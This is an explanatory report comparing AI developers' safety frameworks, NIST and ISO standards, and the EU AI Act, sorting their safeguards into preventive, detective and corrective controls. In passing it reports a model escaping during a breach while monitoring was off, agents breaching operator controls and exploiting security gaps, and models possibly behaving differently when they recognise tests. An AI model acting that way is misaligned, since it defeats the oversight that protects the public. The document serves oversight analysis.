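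Some measurable goals exist outside the main commitments. Anthropic keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which it says are not hard commitments. One was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as productive as all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met this goal in October, almost three months early. The goal concerns how well Anthropic finds weaknesses in its classifiers and sets no limit on how many may remain.

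Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity and uses roughly 20% extra computation. OpenAI now requires it for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its most capable models. A time limit is useful because anyone can add staff response time to it and compare the total with the time it would take for harm to occur.

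### What would make a developer pause?

Halting training or release prevents harm from a model even if the other safeguards are weak. It is also the most expensive safeguard for a developer to use, so the exact conditions that trigger it are important.

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company, whatever other companies did, "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

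Since February 2026, whether Anthropic must delay has depended on its competitors. Anthropic now commits to delay development and deployment in two situations, and both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
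- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It must then delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk.

If a competitor merely introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but need not delay.

Suppose Anthropic trains a highly capable model and can't yet show that it is safe, while a competitor with weak safeguards is three months behind. The first commitment doesn't apply because Anthropic has no secure lead, and the second doesn't apply because the competitor can't make a strong safety argument. The policy then requires no delay, even though two poorly protected models may soon exist. This may be the usual case. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that US frontier companies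 are rarely more than a few months apart (reported in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

The capability part of the trigger is also hard to measure. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, plausibly because of automated research. Anthropic defines this acceleration as double the earlier rate. In its example, progress had been equivalent to multiplying computing power by 9 each year. Doubling that rate would mean two years of progress in one, equivalent to multiplying computing power by 9 × 9 = 81.

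In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that a steady overall rate of progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI's help, because the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement and a steady trend might just continue. Anthropic also admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A preventive control may start late if the developer has trouble measuring its trigger.

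Neither of Anthropic's commitments to delay applies to a model that crosses only the thresholds for chemical or biological weapons. For those risks, Anthropic relies on its promise to maintain existing protections. It can still pause at any time and says it would strongly consider doing so in cases its commitments don't cover.

OpenAI's trigger depends only on the model. If a model reaches High, OpenAI will not deploy it until it has sufficiently minimized the risk. If a model reaches Critical, the requirement to minimize the risk applies during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". The Critical rule matters for theft and misaligned action because both can happen before launch.

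Frameworks also differ in the baseline they use for a threshold. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, according to the excerpts in METR's comparison. Meta considers how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. On that wording, a model might fall below Meta's threshold if equally helpful models were already available, whereas OpenAI's baseline stays fixed as AI spreads.

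Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold "and cannot be mitigated", so the halt is a last resort after other safeguards fail. This is sensible if Meta can tell whether its mitigations work, but the halt then depends on the same judgment as the safeguards it is supposed to back up.

METR found that nine of twelve frameworks included conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development. Six companies had both: Anthropic (under its earlier policy), OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an Emirati company. Amazon and xAI had conditions only for deployment. Halting deployment can keep a dangerous answer from reaching the public, but it does not stop a thief from copying a model that is still in training, or the model from causing harm inside the company.

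### Pauses in 2026

OpenAI acted on its rule in August 2026, when it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. According to Constantin, it paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for deployment and put its largest training run on hold. Acting before it had settled whether Astra met the threshold was right for a preventive control, because waiting for certainty would have meant continuing to train a model that might already be dangerous.

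OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model that escaped in the Hugging Face breach. Its chief scientist said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. If a developer switches on a safeguard only above a capability threshold, an evaluation that underestimates the model can leave the safeguard off.

Anthropic also paused, but by choice. Lotz reports that it delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to secure its weights and improve its alignment work. Amodei said no security incident prompted the delay. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic will also test a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research on improving later ones.

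These actions count in Anthropic's favor, and the six-week delay may have prevented more harm than a strict rule that never applied. But outsiders have little basis to predict the next pause from a voluntary one, and Anthropic could end the current pause at any time without breaching its policy. That may change, since the company plans a framework on the pace of development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

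### Why developers keep their commitments flexible

Anthropic says it dropped its unconditional commitment mainly because of a collective action problem, since catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that developers should slow down, but he calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

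The strength of the argument depends on how much a pause by one company would reduce total risk. The reduction might be very small if rivals would overtake the company within weeks and release equally dangerous models. It could be large if rivals would feel pressure to pause too, or if the company's own model posed a risk that no rival's did. The argument is also weaker for misalignment and theft inside a company, because a rival's carelessness does not make it any safer for Anthropic to leave its weights exposed.

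Conditional promises can also create a deadlock. If every developer adopted only Anthropic's second commitment, none would have to delay unless all the others had strong safeguards. Anthropic hopes developers will break this deadlock by openly demonstrating their safety work. It also requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body, to approve the Risk Report if a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to proceed.

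Anthropic commits to delay only when conditions involving its competitors hold. OpenAI instead has a firm rule, but may adjust the requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

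Other reasons for flexibility are technical. Anthropic found lists of required controls for future models "overly rigid", and had earlier found that specific testing methods could become outdated. Its old three-month testing schedule also led staff to prioritize frequent tests over better ones. Microsoft uses qualitative thresholds because, according to its framework, the understanding of frontier risk is "nascent and evolving".

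These are good reasons not to fix the means in advance, since a company that had promised a particular classifier in 2023 might now have to keep an inferior one. They are weaker reasons for leaving the required result vague, because a developer could let its engineers choose any classifier and still commit to stopping a specified share of attacks in an independent test. The best argument for leaving results vague is that nobody yet knows how to measure some of them well, especially for models that might recognize a test and behave differently.

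### Scoring twelve frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much the frameworks commit companies to. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They recorded supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores.

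Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere, a Canadian AI company, to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion. The gap suggests that companies could promise much more using existing practices, although a practice that suits one company may be hard for another to adopt.

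The median score for risk treatment, which covers safeguards, was 21%, and the peer ceiling was again 54%. These scores don't show whether companies promise mainly prevention or detection. Stelling and colleagues divide safeguards into containment, deployment measures and assurance processes. Their examples of deployment measures include both filters, which can block an answer, and usage monitoring, which may only report it.

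The researchers called safeguards against loss of control, their term for risks such as a model escaping human oversight, "vastly underdeveloped". Companies typically described open research questions instead. Most companies scored near zero on finding previously unidentified risks. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and they often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. Without a stated tolerance, a developer can't show that its residual risk is low enough.

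Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to major decisions, including pauses. Among the excerpts that METR collected, xAI lists quantitative thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". This wording does not commit xAI to using them, although numbers can make a framework look strict. Amazon, by contrast, commits to acting when a model crosses a threshold. It says that its developers "will apply appropriate safeguards", but this leaves open which safeguards are appropriate.

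Independent checks were also scarce. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Several companies measured risk relative to competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could let standards fall across the industry. They also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear explanation.

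The study has important limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and the scoring involved subjective judgment. The criteria come from an earlier proposal by some of the same people, so readers who reject its model of risk management have less reason to accept the scores. Anthropic's score of 34% also predates the February 2026 rewrite of its framework, which added regular Risk Reports but removed the unconditional commitment to pause.

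The study's most important limitation is that it grades only documents. In audit terms, it assesses part of the design and none of the operation, so a company's safeguards may be better or worse than its framework suggests. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and reported that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged the effect on safety minimal, but a reader could not have learned of either lapse from the policy alone.

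Anthropic now promises to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year. The review will cover the policy's main procedural commitments, not "substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published all its Risk Reports on time without testing whether the classifiers they describe block an attack.

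## What do the NIST and ISO standards on AI ask for?

The main NIST and ISO standards on AI ask an organization to identify risks, measure them, choose controls and keep checking them. They call for prevention, detection and correction, but mostly let the organization choose its safeguards and decide how well each must work. Compliance is therefore weak evidence that a particular safeguard stops a particular harm. NIST's newer guidance on misuse and on AI agents is more specific but voluntary.

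### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, released its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023. It is meant for any organization that builds or uses AI. Its central part, set out in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), has four functions:

- Govern covers policies, responsibilities and the organization's attitude to risk.
- Map establishes what a system is for, whom it could affect and what could go wrong.
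- Measure tests the system and tracks its risks.
- Manage decides what to do about those risks and plans for incidents.

JD Supra, a legal publisher, counts 72 specific outcomes across the functions, 13 of them under Manage. NIST says organizations may choose among these outcomes rather than treat them as a checklist.

The four functions are stages of risk management, so they don't correspond to types of control. The table sorts the outcomes that bear most directly on harm into these types. It treats the harmful event as the point when a harmful output or action takes effect.

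| Outcome | What the organization should have | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 2.6 | A demonstration that the system is safe, within the risk tolerance and able to fail safely | Preventive, if a bad result delays deployment |
| Manage 1.1 | A decision on whether development or deployment should proceed | Preventive |
| Measure 2.4 | Monitoring of the system in production | Detective |
| Measure 3.3 | Ways for people to report problems and appeal outcomes | Detective and corrective |
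| Manage 2.3 | Procedures for responding to a previously unknown risk | Corrective |
| Manage 2.4 | Means of overriding or deactivating a system that departs from its intended use | Corrective, and preventive for later harm |
| Manage 4.1 | Post-deployment monitoring plans that include incident response and recovery | Detective and corrective |
| Manage 4.3 | Processes for communicating incidents and recovering from them | Corrective |

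Most of the prevention comes before launch, in the decision whether to deploy. No outcome specifically calls for a blocking monitor, though an organization could choose one in response to a risk.

The framework leaves much open. Its outcome on deactivation, for example, calls for a working mechanism and for people who understand their responsibilities, but sets no time limit. Suppose a company's AI agent starts emailing customer records to strangers at 2 a.m., and the only employee allowed to switch it off arrives at 9. The company has a mechanism and a responsible person, but the agent could keep sending records for seven hours. Another outcome says safety metrics should reflect response times, so a company that followed both might notice the potential delay in advance.

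NIST doesn't label these outcomes by type, whereas ISO/IEC 27002 labels each of its security controls. The *Core* mentions "compensating, detective, deterrent, directive, and recovery controls" once, as options for handling trade-offs. The list omits preventive controls, although the same sentence also suggests removing a system from use, which would prevent further harm.

### Generative AI and misuse

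NIST supplements the framework with profiles, which apply it to a specific setting, application or technology. Its Generative AI Profile of July 2024 covers systems that produce text, images and other content. It lists 12 risks, including help with chemical and biological weapons, and suggests just over 200 actions.

Some of these actions are much more concrete than the outcomes they support. The profile suggests content filters and minimum performance thresholds for approving deployment, which are both preventive. It also suggests post-deployment monitoring for biological and cyber risks, which is detective, and reviews after incidents, which are corrective. But it organizes the actions by AI RMF outcome, so readers have to sort them by control type themselves.

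NIST's guidance on misuse, AI 800-1, is closer to the developers' own frameworks. The current draft is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), by the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a NIST body that the government has since renamed. A dual-use foundation model is a broadly capable model that could also seriously help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

The draft has seven objectives. Two of them, identifying misuse risks and planning for them, prepare the ground for controls. The other five are easier to sort:

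- Protecting the model from unauthorized access is preventive. If a model is safe only while its weights stay secret, the draft recommends developing it only when the risk of theft is sufficiently low, and adjusting or halting work if that risk rises.
- Measuring misuse risk is detective until someone acts on the result.
- Mitigating risk before deployment is preventive. If the safeguards are inadequate, the developer should consider changing or delaying the release.
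- Monitoring and responding to misuse is detective and then corrective.
- Disclosing risk management practices helps outsiders check the other controls.

AI 800-1 also asks developers to get evidence that their safeguards work before relying on them. It says a red team testing them should have relevant expertise, a clear measure of success and at least as much information as a real attacker. If the red team has less time or money than an attacker would, the developer can compensate by making the red team's task easier.

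When the real task is too dangerous to attempt, the red team works on a substitute. The draft says the substitute should be at least as easy as the real task. That way, if skilled testers fail at the substitute, their failure is some evidence that attackers would fail at the real task.

The draft sets no pass mark, and it states that safeguards are often brittle and that few techniques exist for judging them under real-world conditions. It still comes closer than the AI RMF to addressing whether preventive controls work.

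### NIST's work in 2026

Several of these documents are unfinished. As of mid-2026, NIST was revising the 2023 text of its framework, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, which would leave the outcomes in the table largely unchanged. Comments on AI 800-1 closed in March 2025, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version since.

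NIST is also adapting its cybersecurity standards to AI. One of them, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020), is a detailed catalogue of safeguards. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, counted about 1,000 controls in it, found no equivalent for AI, and urged NIST or an industry body to write one. In August 2025, NIST proposed "overlays" that select and adapt controls from the catalogue for particular uses, such as AI agents and model development. Such overlays should help more against the theft of model weights than against a user with a legitimate account who asks for something dangerous.

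The functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework are easier to classify as preventive or detective than those of the AI RMF. The six functions are Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover (Witte, 2026, *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*). Protect is roughly preventive, Detect is detective, and Respond and Recover are mostly corrective.

A draft Cyber AI Profile applies these functions to AI. According to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, it covers securing AI systems, using AI for defense and countering attackers who use AI. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* described it as an initial preliminary draft, with comments due by January 30, 2026. Later in the spring, AlgeriaTech reported that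 the profile was moving toward an initial public draft.

NIST, NSA and CISA published the most specific guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, in October 2026. NSA and CISA are US security agencies, and recent US government documents use "super intelligence" to mean AI. The guidance is for organizations that train or test highly capable agents with little human supervision. It covers incidents in which an agent breaches its operator's controls without anyone instructing it to, so it addresses misaligned action but not misuse.

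It groups ten voluntary practices into five stages: Prepare, Detect, Respond, Recover and Report. The Prepare stage contains most of the prevention. Developers should give an agent only the access its task needs, limit its network connections to an approved list where possible, and expect agents to find and exploit security mistakes frequently. They should also build a way to stop an agent before they need one. After an incident, they should verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume work. This step is corrective, but it also helps prevent the next incident.

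Some of these practices are easy to test. For example, an auditor can check whether a sandboxed agent can reach a website outside the approved list. The AI RMF's call for monitoring in production is harder to test because it could cover anything from a live alert to a quarterly report.

Monitoring is also difficult to do well. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes gaps, barriers and open questions in monitoring, based on three workshops with practitioners and a literature review. NIST held another workshop, on managing AI incidents, in May 2026. Future work includes updating the agency's incident response guidelines and exploring new resources for model developers, according to *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (NIST, 2026). NIST is thus still working out how organizations should achieve several detective and corrective outcomes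 it has recommended since 2023.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and its controls

ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organization uses to direct its work on AI. Organizations can hire an outside auditor to certify that they meet the standard.

An organization following the standard assesses its AI risks and decides how to treat them. It then compares its chosen controls with a reference list in Annex A and writes a "statement of applicability" that justifies including or excluding each control. It must also audit itself, have senior managers review the results and correct any failures to meet the requirements.

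Annex A has 38 controls, on subjects such as company policy, data quality and suppliers. Like the AI RMF, it doesn't label them by type. The table sorts seven of them, with the harmful event again defined as a harmful output or action taking effect.

| Annex A control | What the organization does | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Defines tests for the system and criteria for using them | Preventive, if a failed test delays release |
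| Deployment | Makes sure requirements are met before deployment | Preventive |
| Intended use | Makes sure people use the system as intended | Preventive in aim |
| Event logging | Decides when to keep logs, at least while the system is in use | Detective, if someone checks the logs |
| Operation and monitoring | Plans for monitoring, repairs, updates and support | Detective and corrective |
| External reporting | Lets outsiders report adverse impacts | Detective |
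| Incident communication | Plans how to tell users about incidents | Corrective |

These controls mostly require the organization to define, document or plan something. A developer could meet the logging control by recording every conversation, even if nobody looked at the records until a complaint arrived. Communicating an incident reduces harm only if the recipients can still act on the information, as customers can by changing their passwords after a data leak.

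### What a certificate proves

Suppose two developers identify the risk that their chatbots will help someone make a biological weapon, and each installs a blocking classifier. The first developer documents its reasons, puts someone in charge of the classifier, tests it every quarter and reports the results to senior managers. The classifier stops 60% of test attacks, which is more than the 50% the managers had decided in advance was enough. The second developer's classifier stops 99%, but nobody has recorded why the company chose it, and management has never reviewed the results.

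The first company is in a better position to get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. An auditor might ask how its managers chose 50%, but the standard sets no minimum. The second company would have to fix its procedures first. But if each company faced 1,000 attacks like those in the tests, the first would let through 400 and the second only 10.

The certificate is still better evidence than a written policy, because certification auditors look for records showing that a process is running, and they normally return every year. The first company will probably notice if its classifier gets worse, while the second may not. In auditors' terms, the certificate is evidence of the operating effectiveness of the management process, not of the classifier.

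NIST's catalogue of security controls makes a similar distinction between functionality, the strength of the mechanisms a control provides, and assurance, the confidence one can have in them. A management-system certificate gives some assurance about how a company manages its controls, but it doesn't measure their strength.

Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification in January 2025, four months before it turned on Constitutional Classifiers for Claude Opus 4, so the original certificate could not have shown how well the classifiers worked with that model. A certificate may also cover only some of a company's products or activities, so readers should check its scope.

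### ISO/IEC 23894 and the case for general standards

ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, gives guidance on managing AI risk and is not meant for certification. It adapts ISO 31000, a general risk management standard, by listing sources of risk specific to AI and showing how risk management fits into each stage of a system's life. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it doesn't sort controls into preventive, detective and corrective.

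Its main contribution is to make it harder for organizations that follow it to call a risk "acceptable" without explaining why. It asks them to consider how they will define and measure likelihood and consequences, and how they will account for several risks occurring together, according to *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, a research memo led from Oxford University (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025). It also tells them to review public information about comparable systems.

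Defenders of these standards can reply that the standards are general by design. NIST describes the AI RMF as "non-sector specific" and "use-case agnostic". For example, a rule that every AI system must block 99% of requests about pathogens would be irrelevant to a hospital that uses AI to read X-rays. On this view, the general standard provides the process, and each sector supplies the specific controls and targets.

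This has worked elsewhere. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of aviation, which limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. The OCC (2026), which supervises US national banks, has written a framework for examining how banks use AI, with illustrative controls and risk tiers. NIST is planning an AI RMF profile for critical infrastructure, such as energy and transportation, and European bodies are writing standards to support the EU AI Act.

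The reply defends the standards well, but it doesn't make a certificate stronger evidence about a safeguard. For frontier AI, most of the sector-specific detail comes from the developers' own frameworks, which rarely specify how often a safeguard must work. Formal standards may also take years to catch up, since ISO normally reviews its standards every five years. In a 2026 presentation, Schlenoff noted that no consensus standards for AI agents existed yet.

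### How the developers' frameworks compare

Ziosi and colleagues compared the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with international risk standards. They found that both the frameworks and the standards had strengths in risk treatment, the standards' term for modifying a risk after assessing it.

Developers' frameworks include more safeguards suited to frontier AI than AI risk standards such as ISO/IEC 23894 do. Filtering for misuse, fine-tuning a model and releasing it in stages rarely appear in the standards. A developer trying to stop a chatbot from giving dangerous answers would therefore learn more from another developer's framework than from ISO/IEC 23894.

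The standards are stricter about justifying the choice. They require an organization to explain why it selected a treatment, plan how to carry it out, evaluate whether it worked and decide whether the residual risk is acceptable. If the risk is not acceptable, the organization must treat it further. The frameworks list safeguards that a developer may apply but rarely explain how it will apply them. Ziosi and colleagues call OpenAI's framework a rare exception because it describes how the company selects safeguards and judges whether they are sufficient. They also note that Meta assesses residual risk before deciding on deployment, and that Microsoft considers whether a model's benefits outweigh that risk.

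Some safety standards also rank treatments. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises people who write safety standards, ranks inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last. Applied to a chatbot, this order might favor removing dangerous knowledge from the model over adding a classifier, and a classifier over a warning in the terms of use. The order is a sensible starting point, but removing knowledge could make the model worse at legitimate biology, and a well-tested classifier may work better than a poor attempt at removal.

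The memo compares documents without testing any safeguards, and Anthropic has since rewritten its framework. The memo's recommendations would still address the main weakness of both kinds of document. Ziosi and colleagues want future standards for frontier AI to require developers to report how they apply safeguards in practice and what methods they use to judge whether those safeguards are effective and sufficient. If such a standard also set a minimum result, a certificate could begin to show whether a safeguard works.

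## What does the EU AI Act require?

The EU AI Act is law, unlike the NIST and ISO standards. It bans some uses of AI and requires companies that make "high-risk" systems to design risks out before relying on other safeguards. But the high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The rules for the most capable general-purpose models already apply, and under them developers can largely choose between prevention and detection.

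High-risk systems include those that identify people at a distance, help run critical infrastructure or form part of a medical device. Under the Act, a "provider" develops a system and puts it on the market, and a "deployer" uses it. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots.

### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, which had been due to apply from that August, and added two bans.

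| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Original bans |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties for new models |
| December 2, 2026 | Bans on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material |
| August 2, 2027 | Commission can enforce the duties for general-purpose models already on the market in August 2025 |
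| December 2, 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as critical infrastructure |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The late arrival of European harmonised standards was one reason for the delay. European bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate alone doesn't create that presumption.

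Older systems get a further exemption. If a provider lawfully sells a high-risk system in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements, unless it changes the design significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

### Safe design comes first

The European Commission publishes the amended Act online, and its *Article 9* sets out how providers of high-risk systems must manage risk. Suppose an AI system sets the chlorine dose at a waterworks, where too much chlorine could poison people. The provider has to work through three kinds of measure:

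- Remove or reduce the risk through design, as far as technically feasible. The provider could limit the system's commands to a safe range, so that it cannot order a dangerous dose.
- Control the risks that design cannot eliminate. An unusual dose within the range could trigger an alarm or need an operator's approval.
- Inform deployers and, where appropriate, train them. The manual could explain how a faulty sensor might mislead the system.

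This order favors prevention because the first measures depend least on somebody noticing a problem. The dose limit works even when nobody is in the control room, while the alarm requires an operator to hear it and act in time, and the manual helps only if the operator has read it. ISO/IEC Guide 51 ranks safety measures in much the same way.

The second step can include detective controls, so the order does not guarantee a preventive control for every remaining risk. The article also covers only risks that providers can "reasonably" reduce through design, development or technical information. The limits of "technically feasible" are debatable, since a provider can reduce almost any risk by spending enough or removing enough features. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, a legal analysis, suggests adjusting such advance duties to how severe and uncertain the risk is.

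Article 9 sets stricter testing requirements than most developers' frameworks. Providers must test a high-risk system before selling it, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they have defined in advance. The waterworks provider might decide that the dose must stay within one percent of the target in 99.9% of test hours. Lowering that figure after a bad result would violate the article. However, the provider chooses the threshold, and the Act requires the residual risk to be acceptable without giving a number for acceptable risk.

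### Sorting the other duties

The table sorts the other main duties, with the harmful event defined as the moment a system injures someone or violates their rights. Apart from the bans, these duties apply only to high-risk systems.

| Article | Duty | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Do not sell or use AI for banned practices | Preventive |
| 12 | Build systems that can log events automatically | Detective, if someone checks the logs |
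| 14 | Let people monitor, override and stop the system | Detective, and preventive if they act in time |
| 15 | Make systems accurate, robust and secure | Mostly preventive |
| 20 | Fix, withdraw, disable or recall systems that break the rules | Corrective |
| 72 | Monitor how systems perform after sale | Detective |
| 73 | Report serious incidents, investigate them and take corrective action | Detective and corrective |

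Article 15 includes all three types of control in its rule on cyberattacks. Providers must, "where appropriate", take measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks such as tampering with training data. The article doesn't specify how much of each type to use, so two providers could comply with very different mixtures.

*Article 12* concerns what a system can record. The logs must help people identify risky situations and monitor the system in use, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text.

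Under the Act's definition, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter IX*, monitoring after sale is meant to identify any need for immediate "corrective or preventive actions". *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyze performance data throughout a system's life but sets no schedule for reviewing it. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans by September 2, 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply.

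*Article 20* requires a provider to act immediately if it has reason to think that its system breaks the rules, even if no one has been hurt. This duty is corrective because the fault already exists, but it can prevent harm if the provider finds the fault early.

*Article 73* gives providers up to 15 days to report a serious incident after they or the deployer become aware of it. The limit is ten days after a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. In an ordinary case, 22 days could pass between awareness and official action, which is too late to help people who drank the water on the first day. A report could still protect other towns that use the same system. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes reporting as an "early warning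 system" that lets authorities spot harmful patterns.

Articles 72 and 73 will probably have little practical effect before December 2027, even though they are outside the chapter that the Digital Omnibus postponed. They cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply yet.

### A ban that depends on whether safeguards work

The two new bans come closer than the rest of the Act to requiring effective prevention. They cover AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Selling a system is illegal if its purpose is to produce such material. It is also illegal if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that users can obtain without significant technical modification, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" it and to correct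 observed or reported misuse.

A provider that only scanned the previous day's images and banned the users responsible would probably fail this test, because it would be correcting misuse without reliably preventing it. The Digital Omnibus lists refusal training, content filters and abuse detection among the possible safeguards. Under its introductory text, which helps courts interpret the rules, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of producing the material. The text doesn't quantify "sufficiently", but it focuses on results rather than paperwork.

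The Act has no equivalent ban on general-purpose chatbots that foreseeably help people build weapons. Developers of the most capable models must reduce such risks under the separate rules for general-purpose models, which give them more freedom in how they do so.

### Can the human overseer stop the system?

*Article 14* requires more than the ability to watch. Providers must enable the people overseeing a high-risk system to:

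- understand its limits and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware that they may trust its output too readily;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output;
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

A waterworks screen that showed alarms but didn't let staff change the dose would seem to fail the last two items on the list. But the whole list applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider could argue that a particular system doesn't need a stop button.

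The article describes a halt "in a safe state", which for the waterworks could mean switching to a fixed standard dose of chlorine rather than cutting it off. The danger of untreated water spreading disease therefore doesn't justify the provider leaving out a stop button. Oversight must also aim to prevent or minimize risk, and be in proportion to the system's risks and autonomy. The best reading seems to be that overseers must normally be able to stop a system that acts by itself and could seriously hurt people, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

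However, Article 14 sets no time limit for using the stop button and has no general requirement for a person to approve actions beforehand. Manheim and Homewood would class a stop mechanism as "control", although the Act puts it under oversight.

The article does require prior approval in one case. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before the deployer acts on it. This resembles the two-signature rule for payments and can fail in the same way. EU or national lawmakers can lift the requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate, even though a false match in those settings could lead to an arrest.

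### The most capable general-purpose models

The Act applies stricter rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk from highly capable models that could spread widely and significantly affect public health, safety or society. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a model can qualify if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 55, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act, gives their providers four duties:

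- Evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. This is detective until the developer acts on the results.
- Assess and mitigate systemic risks. The mitigation can be of any type.
- Track and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. This is detective and corrective.
- Protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. This is mostly preventive.

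Article 55 doesn't set an order like the one in Article 9, so it doesn't require a developer to try safe design or blocking before monitoring. Most of the detail comes from the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. The Code is voluntary. Developers may rely on it to show compliance until a harmonised standard is available, but it doesn't give them the presumption of conformity that a standard would.

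The Code's strongest preventive commitment requires signatories to set criteria for acceptable risk, assess the model against them, and use the result to decide whether to continue developing, releasing or using it. This commitment does not depend on competitors, whereas the commitments to delay in Anthropic's own policy do. But signatories write the criteria themselves, so a developer with lenient criteria may rarely have to stop.

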